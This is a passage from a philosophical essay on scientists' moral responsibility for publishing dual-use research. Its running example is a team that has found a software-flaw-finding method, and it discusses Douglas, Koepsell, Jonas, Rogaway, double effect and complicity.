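The reasonable-researcher test protects the team from unfair blame, since it requires no more foresight than a good member of the field would have. But because it does not protect the hospitals, the team should consult someone who knows about computer crime. Douglas's view allows this, because she does not want scientists to face these questions entirely alone and thinks public discussion can help them when they have mapped out a research programme in advance.

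### Slower science and suppressed results

The duty will take up time that scientists could spend on research. Douglas accepts that it may slow science down, but says that everyone gives something up to behave responsibly. A careful driver, for example, takes longer to arrive. She thinks that scientists have the same kind of duty as drivers but a heavier burden, because they can do more harm and are almost always working in unfamiliar conditions.

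The comparison shows why the burden is fair, but not how heavy it may become. A careful driver loses a few minutes. If the flaw-finding team consults a criminologist, warns hundreds of maintainers and waits six months, it may lose credit for the discovery to a rival, and the student who wrote the program may lose her chance of a job. These losses do not cancel the duty, but a reasonable person would take them into account.

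The duty might also suppress useful work. Douglas denies that her view implies forbidding research. She expects the vast majority of research programmes to continue, though scientists may have to carry them out differently. A prohibition is hard to justify because nobody can be sure what a project will discover, knowledge is valuable, and there are many other ways to reduce the harm. One exception might be knowledge that people could use only to do terrible harm.

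But authors who accept Douglas's view may still publish too little. To be reckless or negligent is to create a risk, and a team that withholds its paper creates none. Douglas also wants scientists to count the value of knowledge, but the two faults she names do not clearly include withholding something that people needed. An author who worried only about committing those faults would usually decide not to publish.

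### Research that a scientist should refuse

Koepsell goes further than Douglas and thinks scientists should refuse to investigate something at all when the only or most likely application of the work is harmful or deadly. He wants scientists to make this judgement themselves, before they spread their ideas, and to learn how to do so as part of their training. He does not want officials to police what scientists think about.

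Koepsell starts from medical ethics, where the Belmont Report, an American statement of principles for research on human subjects, requires respect for persons, beneficence and justice. These principles protect the people who take part in an experiment. Koepsell would extend them to everyone a discovery might endanger because, he argues, "we are all human subjects of certain inquiries".

Koepsell's main example is ice-nine, a form of water in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle* that stays solid at room temperature. It turns any water it touches into more ice-nine, so a single piece could freeze the oceans. It would also have a good use, because people could skate on it in summer. Koepsell concludes that talk of dual use may be "a bit of a red herring", since almost anything has some good use and some bad one.

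Scientists often defend dangerous research by saying that somebody will make the discovery eventually, so people with good intentions should make it first. Koepsell calls this the "eventual" fallacy, because it would justify any research whatever. He proposes what he admits is a crude calculation instead. Let R be the risk, L the likelihood that someone else will independently discover and use the thing, and P the potential benefit of investigating it now. The research is justified only if

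L + P > R

For ice-nine, he sets R at 100, L at 99 and P at 0 because there is no cure. The left side is 99, so the scientist should refuse. For smallpox research after the disease was eradicated, he sets R at 90, L at 70 and P at 10. The left side is 80, so this research fails as well.

Koepsell's calculation does not work well even for his own example. Ice-nine fails by a single point, and he says that L, the likelihood that someone else will discover it, would rise to 100 over a long enough period. A benefit of 1, perhaps from summer skating, would then be enough to justify the research. Using L this way repeats the "eventual" fallacy, because the likelihood that someone else will discover ice-nine does not show that discovering it first would help anyone, and Koepsell himself says it would not. A better calculation would compare the expected harm if the scientist goes ahead with the expected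 harm if she doesn't.

Koepsell's view of publication does not depend on the numbers. He says scientists must not increase L themselves by spreading knowledge that leads others to something dangerous, unless the benefits are compelling. He is also more willing to let scientists think about deadly things than publish on them. For sufficiently deadly subjects, he says, they should "at least" refrain from disseminating certain kinds of knowledge.

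Koepsell and Douglas could disagree about the flaw-finding method. Suppose six in ten of its users would be thieves, but the other four would maintain the programs that nearly every hospital runs. If "most likely application" means the most common use, the team should refuse to publish under Koepsell's standard. Douglas would compare how much harm and good the method would do, and might tell the team to publish. Her approach seems better here, because one maintainer can protect more people than several thieves can rob.

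In January 1947 *The Atlantic Monthly* printed a letter in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener refused to send one of his wartime papers to a scientist working on guided missiles at an aircraft company. Wiener added that he did not expect to publish any future work that might do damage in the hands of irresponsible militarists. He conceded that the scientist could get the paper elsewhere and that his refusal was therefore mainly a protest.

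Wiener hardly needed to predict anything when he refused this request, because he knew who wanted the paper and why. He was like a chemical supplier with one suspicious customer. His decision about future publications was harder to defend, because it would also keep his results from readers who had nothing to do with missiles.

### Responsibilities that a team holds together

Koepsell and Wiener leave a great deal to the individual's conscience. Politi (2024), in *The collective responsibilities of science*, thinks Douglas does too, and quotes a later chapter in which she says that freedom and responsibility "must rest with the individual scientist". He argues that the responsibilities of science fall mainly on research groups, because groups produce the knowledge and their members differ in skill, time and power. A junior researcher who has to finish an article by the end of the month is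 poorly placed to change the habits of her field, while a famous professor might be able to.

Politi takes his model of a responsible group from the philosopher Stephanie Collins. She imagines six strangers at a beach, one of whom is drowning. The other five can save him with a motorboat, but only if each does a different part of the work, and only one of them, Laura, knows how. Laura tells the others what to do, and they do it because she told them, though they could overrule her if she proved incompetent. On Collins's account, a group can have duties of its own when its members commit themselves to its decisions, its way of deciding draws on their views without merely adding them up, and they do what the decisions require.

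Members without a special task still have what Collins calls membership duties. At a minimum, they must check that the person with the task is doing it, and step in if she isn't. Politi relies on these duties to prevent a group from leaving ethics to one person and forgetting about it. He cites evidence that some laboratories recruit an ethicist to satisfy a funder and leave her to look after "the ethics part".

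In the flaw-finding team, one member might talk to maintainers, estimate the risk and plan the warnings while another finishes the proof. The student who wrote the program would have to find out whether anyone had thought about intruders, and object if nobody had, but she would not have to become an expert on computer crime. Politi suggests that laboratories write such arrangements into a policy at the start of a project, revise it as people join, and provide for junior members who lack the power to object.

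This largely answers the complaint that Douglas's view demands too much of individuals. It also helps with poor forecasting, because a team can give the job to its best forecaster. But Politi uses "social responsibility" chiefly to mean a duty to bring about good changes, and misuse is not his main subject. He thinks existing codes and ethics committees already help prevent harm. He explains how to share out the job of judging risk but not how much risk is too much, so a well-organised team could still disagree about whether to publish.

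A whole field is also harder to organise than a team. Politi points out that the members of a specialty are scattered around the world, and that people in very large groups may do nothing because they think their own contribution makes no difference. A mathematician who works alone has no group to share the task with, so she bears the individual responsibility that Douglas described.

### How Douglas extended her view

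Politi's criticism applies less well to some of Douglas's other work, which gives the scientific community duties of its own. In *The moral terrain of science*, Douglas (2014) classifies scientists' responsibilities along four dimensions: whether a responsibility is to scientific reasoning, the scientific community or society; whether it is general or belongs to a role; whether it is a minimum demand or an ideal; and whether an individual or a community bears it. Douglas uses this classification to clarify the dispute over publishing the H5N1 flu studies.

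Two people might agree that the flaw-finding team must warn maintainers, but disagree about whether it must also help small clinics install the repairs. One may regard that help as a minimum requirement, and the other as admirable but optional. The 2003 argument is about avoiding recklessness and negligence, a minimum that a scientist can meet while still falling well short of the ideal.

In her conference talk *The Aims of Science and Responsible Research*, Douglas argued that both the minimum standards and the ideals are more demanding for the scientific community than for individual scientists. This gives her a partial reply to Lefevere and Schliesser. If a field never discussed intruders, an individual member may have done all that anyone could fairly ask, even though the field as a whole had not.

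Douglas (2021), in *Scientific freedom and social responsibility*, describes a change in what scientific bodies expect. In the second half of the twentieth century, the prevailing view was that social responsibility conflicted with the freedom to do research, but recent statements link the two. The International Science Council (2020), for instance, says that the free and responsible practice of science includes recognising the work's "benefits and possible harms". *On Being a Scientist*, a guide that American universities use to train researchers, has changed too. According to Michigan State University's *Shaping the Future of Science*, the 1989 edition dealt narrowly with research integrity, the 1995 edition added a duty to communicate findings, and the 2009 edition mentioned wider duties to society without fully defining them. Douglas sits on the committee writing the next edition, which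 it hopes to publish at the end of 2026.

Statements by professional bodies give scientists who accept them a second reason to think about misuse, because the duty that Douglas derived in 2003 from being a moral agent becomes part of the job as well, though the statements do not prove that she was right. Douglas adds that society now also expects scientists to benefit humanity. This expectation makes it harder to defend withholding results. If the flaw-finding team hides a method that could protect hospitals, it may not have been reckless or negligent, but it has failed to deliver a benefit it could have.

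Her most recent work is about institutions. In The HPS Podcast's *Heather Douglas on Rethinking Science's Social Contract* (2025), she discusses the tacit agreement that shaped science in the twentieth century. It separated basic from applied research, determined how science was funded and shielded scientists from wider accountability. She wants a new agreement that makes public trust central and gives scientists stronger institutional support.

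She set out part of this plan in *A Science Funding System Beyond the Linear Model*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology* in April 2026. She divides research into six kinds, each with its own funding and its own form of accountability. They include research towards a practical goal set by a government agency, research in partnership with a section of the public, and research driven by scientists' curiosity. She thinks this division would clarify what scientists are responsible for, and to whom, so that they would no longer have to meet all of society's needs all the time.

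The choice between responsibility and autonomy is less stark in this plan than it was in 2003. Scientists who work for an agency must accept that the agency may redirect their work, and those who work with a patients' group must give up some autonomy to the group. Scientists who follow their curiosity would keep more of their freedom. Douglas would fund them by lottery, after screening out unacceptable proposals. The checks she lists cover the researcher's competence, biosafety in work with pathogens, and past fraud. The flaw-finding team could pass all these checks and win the lottery, but would still have to decide for itself whether to publish.

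## The view that responsibility lies in research practice rather than in the knowledge produced

The flaw-finding team made many choices before it had a theorem. Suppose it took its grant from a spy agency that wanted to find flaws quickly and had no interest in repairing them. The benchmark in its field, a standard test for comparing methods, scores each method by how many flaws it finds in an hour, so nobody earns credit for helping to fix any. The team used hospital software as its data because old copies were easy to get, and its draft calls the programs "targets". None of these choices appears in the theorem, which is still neutral.

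Some philosophers and scientists say that responsibility lies in the activity of research rather than in the knowledge it produces. Lacey accepts that social values can influence the choice of what to study. On the practice view, researchers are responsible for that choice and for the many smaller choices that follow it.

It is less clear what this view implies about publishing. It might mean that society may restrict how scientists work but never what they report. It might leave an author's duties unchanged, since publishing is also part of research practice. Or it might shift the main duty to an earlier stage, when researchers choose a project.

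### Experiments as actions

The philosopher Hans Jonas argued in a 1976 article that scientists could no longer claim the freedom of pure thought. *A ciência pode tudo?* (de Oliveira and de Souza, 2021) reconstructs his argument from a later version of the article. The argument starts with the old ideal of knowledge as contemplation. A thinker who only contemplated the world changed nothing in it. He had to work carefully, deceive nobody and share what he found, but these were just the duties of a good scientist. Jonas called this kind of science a "moral island", where truth was free to everyone because knowing it hurts nobody and leaves no less of it for others.

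Jonas thought modern science was no longer separate from action but still claimed the privileges of that separation. Scientists now learn mostly by experiment, and experiments act on the world. De Oliveira and de Souza write that scientists are entirely free to think but not entirely free to act. Jonas also pointed out that outsiders help steer research. People who apply its results supply it with new problems, and governments and firms fund it because they expect something in return. He found the demand for unconditional freedom contradictory, since only someone outside science could grant it.

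One of Jonas's main examples was recombinant DNA, which was then new. To find out what an altered organism can do, a biologist has to make it, because no simulation can show this. The organism reproduces and may escape the laboratory, so the harm could happen before anyone had written a paper. Jonas thought astronomy was the only natural science that still just observed its objects. In *Technology and Responsibility*, he argued more broadly that new powers have changed the nature of human action, and that ethics must change with it.

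The argument about experiments applies to little of mathematics or computing. If the flaw-finding team runs its method on copies of programs, on its own machines, the experiment affects nobody else, and neither does proving the theorem. On this argument alone, the team would still be on the moral island. Jonas's remarks about money apply better to the team's case. Taking a spy agency's grant does not by itself make the team responsible for later break-ins, but the team learns from the grant who wants the method and why, so it can hardly say that it could not foresee them.

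### Choosing what to find out

*The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work* (2015), by the cryptographer Phillip Rogaway, makes a case that applies to people who prove theorems. Two years earlier, Edward Snowden had disclosed mass surveillance by intelligence agencies, and most of Rogaway's colleagues seemed to feel that this had nothing to do with them. Rogaway answered that cryptography "rearranges power" because it affects who can read what and who can keep a secret. He calls this implicit politics, meaning that scientists change power relations as a by-product of technical work. They can do this without noticing, which is unlikely with overt politics such as signing a manifesto.

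Rogaway supports his claim by comparing what became of two papers. In 1981 David Chaum proposed a way for people to send email without an observer learning who was writing to whom. Each message passes through a series of relays. The sender encrypts the message once for each relay, and each relay removes one layer of encryption, waits until it has collected several messages, and sends them on in a different order. In 1982 Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali introduced a mathematically precise way to define secure encryption and prove that a scheme meets that definition.

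By October 2015, Chaum's paper had 4,481 citations and Goldwasser and Micali's had 3,818. But when Rogaway listed the ten most cited papers that built on each, the two lists had no conference or journal in common. The main cryptography conferences had taken up Goldwasser and Micali's line of work and largely left Chaum's to others. Rogaway says Chaum's problem can be treated just as rigorously, so he rejects the explanation that Goldwasser and Micali were rigorous and Chaum was not. Still, more than twenty years passed before anyone published a formal definition for Chaum's problem.

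Two lists of ten papers are weak evidence. They suggest that the mathematics did not force cryptographers to leave Chaum's problem, but they cannot show whether politics, fashion or training led them to do so. If Rogaway is right, every theorem at those conferences could be true, neutral and harmless, and the field would still have failed people who needed private messages. Checking papers before publication could not have revealed this failure, because it consisted of research that cryptographers did not do. The duty to avoid recklessness and negligence does not obviously cover it either, since the cryptographers created no risk.

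Rogaway concludes that scientists must choose work that promotes the social good, or at least refuse work that damages it, and must decide which organisations they will work for. He says they owe this partly because they belong to a profession. He concedes that it can be impossible to foresee whether a line of work will do good or ill, and that this division may be too simple. He also thinks very few scientists live this way. When a researcher whose work seemed to him a collection of military projects applied for a job in his department, she told him that she felt no social responsibility and was "a body without a soul".

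Marc Lappé, an official in California's health department, had made a similar argument to Congress during the dispute over recombinant DNA. In testimony printed in the House Committee on Science and Technology's *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (1977), he argued that political and social forces shape the choice of subject, the methods of testing and the first uses of the data. He gave the example of screening programmes for sickle cell anaemia, which doctors could then neither cure nor detect before birth. The programmes began without involving the public. Black Americans who needed ordinary health care instead got a test and a label, and many people, including doctors, came to think that merely carrying the gene was harmful or shameful. Although a carrier test can be accurate, the people who set up the programmes were still responsible for offering it before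 the care.

In *Forbidden Knowledge and Science as Professional Activity*, the philosopher of technology Deborah Johnson (1996) doubted that we can learn much about modern science from the biblical story of the forbidden tree, and thought we should ask about the autonomy of science instead. Treating science as a profession makes that question easier to ask. The truth of mathematics doesn't settle what mathematicians may do, just as the truth of anatomy doesn't entitle surgeons to operate as they please. In later work, Johnson argued that the people who decide what knowledge to create are making value choices, and that they never know everything that would follow from it. She thought arguments about forbidding research distract people from the more important matter of who chooses its direction, and how.

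### What counts of papers and patents can show

In 2022 Abeba Birhane and colleagues tried to measure how far research practice in artificial intelligence is from neutral. For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, they read 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. Authors mostly praised their work for qualities such as performance, efficiency and novelty. Only 15 per cent of the papers explained how the project met a need in society, and 1 per cent discussed possible harm. These figures describe earlier practice, since the papers dated from 2008–09 and 2018–19, before NeurIPS began asking authors to describe the broader impact of their work.

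A larger study, published in *Nature* in 2025 by Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, Birhane and their colleagues, looked at what happened afterwards to papers in computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. According to Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!*, they collected more than 19,000 research papers and more than 23,000 patents. They also read a smaller sample by hand, which Nature Asia (2025) describes as 100 papers and 100 patents chosen at random. In this sample, 90 per cent of the papers and 86 per cent of the patents extracted data about human beings. Sampling error alone could put the true share of papers anywhere between about 83 and 94 per cent, so the finding is fairly secure.

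In a passage that LatestLY quotes, the authors also report that the number of papers linked to patents that enable surveillance increased fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s. They found that the wording of papers often hid what the work was for, since "object" had become a common word for things that included people.

In a preprint of the study, Kalluri and her colleagues (2023) asked whether a few institutions were responsible for most of this. At 74 per cent of the institutions with papers that later patents drew on, most of those papers had contributed to surveillance patents. The same was true of 83 per cent of nations and 70 per cent of subfields. The *Nature* article may give different figures, but if these are roughly right, it was normal in the field for patented uses of a paper to include surveillance.

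These studies are good evidence against the claim that computer vision as a whole has no tendency to serve one purpose more than another, but they are much weaker evidence about whether any particular author did wrong.

A university might have published 500 computer-vision papers, of which patents drew on 20, and 12 of those 20 fed into surveillance patents. It would count among the 74 per cent, although its other 488 papers had no known connection with surveillance. The fivefold increase is also in the number of papers, so part of it could reflect the growth of the field. "Data about human beings" is a broad category too, covering what is extracted both by a program that detects pedestrians so that a car can brake and by one that follows demonstrators through a city.

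An author whose paper is cited in a surveillance patent may not deserve blame. An inventor may cite a paper only to explain how his invention differs from it, and many inventions never become products. If a product does come from the paper, blame still depends on whether the author could have foreseen it, whether he could have reduced the harm without unreasonable sacrifice, and whether the good uses justified the risk. Patent records don't show any of this, or whether the author, a supervisor or a funder chose the project.

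The counts may matter more for how much blame future authors deserve, because they change what a reasonable colleague would foresee. A researcher who published a method for tracking people in 1995 might have had little reason to think about surveillance, but since the *Nature* study it has been hard to claim that nobody in the field had thought of it.

### Restricting conduct but never results

If truth is neutral and only practice can be wrong, it may seem to follow that society can restrict how scientists work but must leave their results alone. *The production of forbidden knowledge* distinguishes knowledge that is forbidden because researchers could get it only by unacceptable means from knowledge that is forbidden because it is itself dangerous. Someone who holds this view will recognise only the first kind.

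Unacceptable research methods are fairly common. Jonas cites the experiments in Nazi concentration camps. *Forbidden Knowledge in Scientific Research* (Silk, 2019) gives the less obvious example of small lumps of human brain tissue, grown in a laboratory, that developed brain waves like those of premature babies. Some people worry that such tissue could become sentient. If it did, researchers would be wronging the tissue itself, and withholding the results would not undo that.

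But the proposal needs a further premise, that results cannot harm anyone, or at least not badly enough to justify a limit. Jonas seems to supply it when he says that truth in a person's head hurts nobody and takes nothing from anyone else. This is believable for astronomy but false for the location of a spare key. An intruder who learns the flaw-finding method may use it, and the hospital is less safe even before he does. Jonas himself made an exception for personal secrets, which is hard to justify unless telling people the truth can sometimes wrong someone. He also described how knowing and doing are fused in modern science, so it is odd to cite him in support of separating them again at publication.

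The philosopher Janet Kourany gives an example in which publishing a theory can do harm even if nobody misuses it. In *Should Some Knowledge Be Forbidden?* (2022), she observes that scientists have claimed for centuries that women are intellectually inferior to men and black people to white people. Others have corrected these claims for just as long, yet scientists keep making them, and research has documented the harm that publishing them does. One study she cites is Ilan Dar-Nimrod and Steven Heine's *Exposure to Scientific Theories Affects Women's Math Performance*.

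Kourany accepts that freedom of research is of the highest importance, but uses constraints that people already recognise to argue for tighter restrictions on research into cognitive differences linked to race and gender. Although her restrictions would apply to the activity of research, she justifies them partly by the harm that published claims do, and that reason could apply even to a study with willing volunteers and faultless methods. Banning a study also suppresses the result more completely than any rule about publication, such as a year's delay, because even the researchers never learn what they would have found. So a society that restricted only conduct would not necessarily have freer knowledge.

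One objection to Kourany is that scientists correct bad research by doing better research, and a broad restriction could stop the better research too. Lappé's testimony to Congress contains an alternative. He said that even if data showed that groups of children differed genetically in how easily they learned, a society could reasonably ignore the data and teach all its children alike, for the sake of trust and cohesion. This approach leaves the research alone and limits what officials do with it, but it would not help a girl who has already read that she is bad at mathematics.

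A narrower principle still holds, which is that nobody may make scientists deny a result that the evidence supports or report one that it does not. This protects the honesty of science from governments and firms that dislike the facts. But a team can follow this principle and still wait six months to publish while maintainers repair their software.

### Publishing as part of the practice

The second conclusion is that publication duties stay as they were, because publishing is itself part of research practice. This requires only the further premise, which seems right, that people are responsible for what they tell others as they are for their other actions. Jonas's own list of a scientist's duties includes communicating results, which is an action rather than a form of contemplation.

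This duty to communicate is also a reason to publish, and it counts against secrecy in ordinary cases. If sharing results is part of being a good scientist, the team that found the flaw seems to have a professional obligation to publish, whatever intruders may do. But on Heather Douglas's account of roles, the team would have to show that its duty to share removes its duty of care, and calling research a practice does not show that.

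The conclusion that the team must take care in publishing is sound but fairly modest, because it does not settle how much care is enough or whether to publish at all. To decide those questions, the team still has to consider the likely harms and benefits, and the distinction between knowledge and practice does not help with that.

Thinking of publication as a practice helps the team notice that it is responsible for more than the decision to release the paper. It also chose the title, the worked example and the word "targets". In the computer-vision papers, an author who writes "object" when she means people has said nothing false, and a specialist will understand her. A member of parliament or a civil-rights lawyer who reads the same sentence may not realise that the method follows individuals through a crowd. Writing "people" would give almost no help to anyone who wanted to misuse the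 method, since such readers already understand the jargon, but it would help those who might want to regulate it. Clear wording is therefore a precaution that has little downside, and authors can take it even when they have good reasons to publish everything.

### Moving the duty back to the choice of project

Finally, one might conclude that researchers should take the most care when choosing a research question, because a finished result is hard to contain. Team members remember it, the student who wrote the program may take that knowledge to another job, and colleagues who have read drafts may mention it. Even if everyone keeps quiet, others may be able to infer the result from related papers. It therefore seems safer to choose a different question than to try to keep the result secret.

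This conclusion also requires that researchers can recognise a dangerous project before they start it, and that refusing the project would prevent much of the harm. The first premise is true of only some projects. The scientists who made H5N1 flu spread between ferrets set out to learn whether it could, so anyone could see the danger in the question, but a rule about choosing projects would probably not have stopped the Australian mousepox accident. The second premise depends on whether somebody else would soon do the same work.

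Researchers also know less about a result before they start than when they publish it, as Thomas Douglas noted. Engineers face a version of this problem called the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, who pointed out in 1980 that a technology is easiest to control when its effects are hardest to predict.

Suppose a laboratory is considering twenty projects. Nineteen are harmless and equally valuable, and one will produce a dangerous method of no other value, but nobody can tell which. The only safe choice at the start is to give up all twenty, including the nineteen good ones. If the laboratory does all the work and withholds the dangerous method, it keeps the nineteen, but the method may leak. If the chance of a leak is one in three, giving up all twenty is better only if a leak would do more than 57 times as much harm as one good project does good. If the laboratory can identify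 the dangerous project in advance, it can refuse that one and lose nothing.

The main duty falls at the start of research only when the question itself reveals the danger, or when the possible harm is so great that even a small chance of it justifies giving up a lot of good work. Jonas's altered organisms might be a third case, because making them is itself dangerous and waiting until publication would be too late. In other cases, the good lost by refusing early outweighs the harm prevented. Refusing also keeps the team from putting the result to good use, such as by warning people about flaws it would have found.

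Choosing a project well at the start is also difficult in practice. *Forbidden Knowledge*, a report published in *Science* in 2005, found that researchers felt more affected by informal constraints than by laws or official guidelines, and that some had learned of an unspoken rule only when their work broke it and someone complained. A scientist who chooses her project by guessing what will cause trouble may avoid harmless but unpopular subjects and choose dangerous ones that nobody has complained about yet. Formal review may not help her much either. Heather Douglas thinks much of research oversight rests on an outdated idea of what scientists owe society.

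Rogaway's version of the early duty avoids some of these difficulties because it requires less foresight. A cryptographer can notice that her field has neglected private messaging for twenty years, or that all her funders want to watch other people, without predicting a particular crime. She can ask whom a line of research is likely to help and redirect her work towards the people it has left out. For the flaw-finding team, this might have meant studying automatic repair, or at least asking the spy agency to fund repair as well as flaw-finding.

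The team has a finished draft and cannot make that choice again for this project. If it chose carelessly, that does not excuse it from taking care now. In that case it may even owe the maintainers more help, because it looked for a way into their programs without considering how they would close it.

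## Whether another person's wrongful choice relieves the publisher

Suppose the flaw-finding team publishes, and a thief uses its method to steal a clinic's patient records. The team can say that it stole nothing. The thief picked the clinic and took the records knowing they were not his, and he could have chosen not to. On this view, the theft is his alone because his free choice came between the publication and the harm. Lawyers call such a choice a *novus actus interveniens*, a new intervening act that can break the chain of responsibility running back to an earlier one.

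Like the appeal to unpredictability, this defence does not depend on the content being neutral. It also covers only wrongful uses. If a well-meaning technician tries the team's program on a working drug pump and the pump stops, the team cannot cite another person's wrongful choice to excuse the harm to the patient.

### Removing responsibility and reducing it

The team might mean that the thief's choice removes its responsibility, so it may ignore break-ins when deciding whether to publish. Or it might mean only that his choice reduces its responsibility, so it must consider break-ins but deserves less blame for them than he does.

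Another person's wrongful choice does not always relieve those who contributed to it. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises, Inc.*, Judge Luttig (1997) recounts how Lawrence Horn hired James Perry to kill Horn's ex-wife and eight-year-old son so that Horn would get the $2 million the boy had received in settlement for an injury. Perry did not know his victims and killed for money, so his choice was about as free as a choice can be, yet nobody thinks it relieved Horn of responsibility.

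The team will answer that Horn wanted the deaths, whereas it wants no break-ins. That is a real difference in intention, but it does not depend on the free choice of the killer or the thief. A landlord who gives a tenant's key to her violent ex-husband just to get him out of the office does not intend an assault either. The landlord still bears serious responsibility for the assault, even though the ex-husband freely chooses to commit it.

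The claim would also undermine the team's best argument for publishing, which is that maintainers will repair flaws and so prevent break-ins. Those break-ins would have been thieves' free choices too. If such choices put break-ins outside the team's concern, preventing them is no reason to publish.

Thomas Douglas sets out the weaker claim in a chapter of Rappert and Selgelid's *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics* (2013). Someone might discount the misuse of a scientist's work because she merely allows it, because she does not intend it, or because it requires another person to act immorally, which would make her at most an accomplice. Douglas does not decide whether these arguments succeed, but he suggests that people who accept them could still calculate the expected value of publishing and give some outcomes less weight.

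Counting a break-in for less because a thief chooses it helps the team only if the discount applies to the break-ins the paper makes possible and not to those it prevents. On the earlier estimates, the paper leads to 150 extra break-ins and prevents 400. If every break-in counts for half, these become 75 and 200, and the ratio is unchanged. Discounting only the break-ins the team makes possible seems the wrong way round, since most people think it worse to help a burglar than to fail to stop one. If those break-ins should instead count for more, each would have to count for more than two and two-thirds times as much as a prevented one before they outweighed the 400.

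Blame is a separate question from the decision, but it is not a fixed amount to be divided up either. The thief is fully to blame for stealing, whether or not the team was careless, and his guilt does not make the team any less careless. In *When Intent Isn't Enough*, an essay from May 2026, Williams-Jones says that researchers, institutions, funders and governments share responsibility for dual-use research, but he denies that sharing it makes it smaller. He offers little argument for this, though the murder for hire supports him, because Horn's guilt does not reduce Perry's.

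A careless team does less wrong than a malicious thief, as the weaker claim holds. But this is because of the team's own aims and precautions, and the thief's free choice does not further reduce the team's wrong.

### The doctrine of double effect

Because so much depends on what the team intends, philosophers have turned to the doctrine of double effect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, a person may sometimes cause a harm as a side effect of a good result, even when causing the same harm as a means to that result would be wrong. The doctrine goes back to Thomas Aquinas, who believed that a private person may never intend to kill. In self-defence, he argued, the defender intends to save his own life and only foresees the attacker's death.

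Suzanne Uniacke, who wrote the chapter on double effect in Rappert and Selgelid's book, gives the traditional conditions under which an act with a good and a bad effect is permissible:

1. The act itself is morally good, or at least indifferent.
2. The agent does not intend the bad effect.
3. The good effect comes directly from the act, and not from the bad effect.
4. The good effect is desirable enough to compensate for the bad one.

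In her main example, a driver's brakes fail on a hill. The driver can avoid the oncoming traffic and some children on a crossing only by swerving left, where a pedestrian has just stepped off the kerb. Swerving a car is not wrong in itself. The driver does not intend to hit the pedestrian, which she can check by asking whether her plan would still have worked if he had escaped. The turn saves the children, whereas the collision would have saved them if she had used him as a shield. Finally, she protects several people at the risk of one. She would have failed this last condition if she had swerved towards him to spare a dog.

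The flaw-finding team could meet all four conditions. Telling people a true result is at least morally indifferent. The team's plan would work even if no thief ever read the paper, so the team does not intend the break-ins. Maintainers repair flaws because they have the method, and the 400 prevented break-ins outweigh the 150.

Now suppose the team refuses to warn anyone because it expects a wave of break-ins to frighten software companies into making repairs they have put off for years. The team still hates thieves, and it may be right about the companies. But its plan works only if the break-ins happen, so it cannot call them a side effect.

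Fuller statements of the doctrine are stricter than the list. Uniacke says that a morally certain harm must weigh more than a merely probable one, and that an agent who can get the good effect without the bad one should do so. So the driver must sound her horn, and the team must send its warnings first if a month's notice would prevent most of the harm. The doctrine permits a team that meets every condition to publish, but does not require it to.

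### Uniacke's test for harm that someone else does

Some writers treat dual-use research as a straightforward case of double effect. Briggle (2005), in *Double Effect and Dual Use*, draws a parallel between the two and suggests that the doctrine's conditions may help clarify the concepts. Uniacke thinks the fit is imperfect. In a typical case of double effect, the agent is nearly sure of the harm, cannot avoid it, and causes it directly. A scientist who publishes a result often cannot say how likely misuse is, and someone else would commit it.

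Uniacke therefore asks whether the doctrine applies at all to harms that pass through another person's decision, and compares three examples. In the first, the driver swerves, and her car hits the pedestrian only because a stranger jostles him into its path. In the second, a man refuses to tell the Gestapo where a Jewish family is hiding, although they threaten to torture a hostage unless he does. In the third, a woman takes a job as a bartender, knowing that however careful she is, she will almost certainly one day serve somebody who then drives drunk and may kill someone.

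She sees no reason in principle why the doctrine could not cover all of these, but she thinks the bartender comes closest to the scientist. The bartender and a scientist whose paper helps a criminal both give the wrongdoer something he uses, while the man who refuses the Gestapo gives the torturers nothing they use.

Uniacke draws a test from this comparison. People must take another person's wrongdoing into account, and may have to answer for it, if they could reasonably foresee it and their own act provided the means or the opportunity. They then also have a duty to try to prevent the harm, which is stronger than everyone's general duty to prevent wrongdoing. Uniacke points out that writers on dual use have concentrated on foresight and said much less about supplying the means.

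The flaw-finding team meets both conditions of this test, since it can foresee break-ins and its method is a means of committing them. A shop that sells kitchen knives meets the test too. The test therefore identifies people who have to justify what they do, and most of them can. The test does not set a limit on acceptable harm, which Uniacke leaves to the judgement of proportion in the doctrine's last condition. She also says that the two conditions are sufficient for responsibility, but does not claim they are necessary.

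Neither part of the test mentions intention, which is an advantage she does not dwell on. Utilitarians reject the doctrine of double effect because they think an agent's intentions make no difference to whether her act is right. They could still accept that someone who knowingly gives others the means to do harm must take that harm into account.

### What a helper knew, contributed and wanted

Uniacke's bartender helps a wrongdoer without being on his side. Philosophers disagree about how much being on the wrongdoer's side matters to complicity, which is responsibility for helping with another person's wrong.

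Christopher Kutz argues in *Complicity* (2000) that people are accountable for what others do when they intentionally take part in it, even if their own share made no difference. Taking part intentionally means acting with the aim of doing one's share of something done together. Someone who keeps watch while a gang empties a hospital's servers is complicit even if nobody comes near the building. The team has no such aim, so it is not complicit with the thief in Kutz's central sense. He treats people who only facilitate the wrongs of others as a harder case.

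Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin argue in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013) that a person is complicit if she contributes, or at least might contribute, to another's wrong and knows or should know that she is doing so. How much blame she deserves depends on how bad the wrong is, how voluntary and well informed her act was, and how much it contributed. She can be complicit without sharing the wrongdoer's purpose, but sharing it makes her more blameworthy.

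Kutz's account and Lepora and Goodin's are suited to different cases. Suppose one author admires thieves and writes a guide for them, hoping to be part of their next robbery, but his advice is too bad to help anybody. Another publishes an excellent method with no thought of thieves, although every colleague warned her about them, and a hundred robberies follow. Kutz's account better explains what is wrong in the first case, while Lepora and Goodin's is more useful for the second. The second author is much more like the scientists in disputes about publication, who rarely want to help criminals.

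Lepora and Goodin also think that complicity can be the right choice. One of their cases concerns the aid agencies that fed and treated refugees after the Rwandan genocide, in camps where some of the killers had taken control and lived off the same supplies. An agency could know that it was helping murderers and still be justified in staying. On this account, complicity counts against an act, but other considerations can outweigh it. An author might accept that her paper will make her complicit in some break-ins and publish it anyway because it will prevent others.

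An author can be practically certain that somebody will misuse her paper without suspecting anyone in particular. The law professor Volokh, in *Crime-Facilitating Speech* (2005), accepts that it is usually wrong to do something knowing that it will help a criminal. But he thinks this principle does not apply to someone who sells chemicals or chemistry books to the public, knowing that some buyers will use them for crimes and others for lawful purposes.

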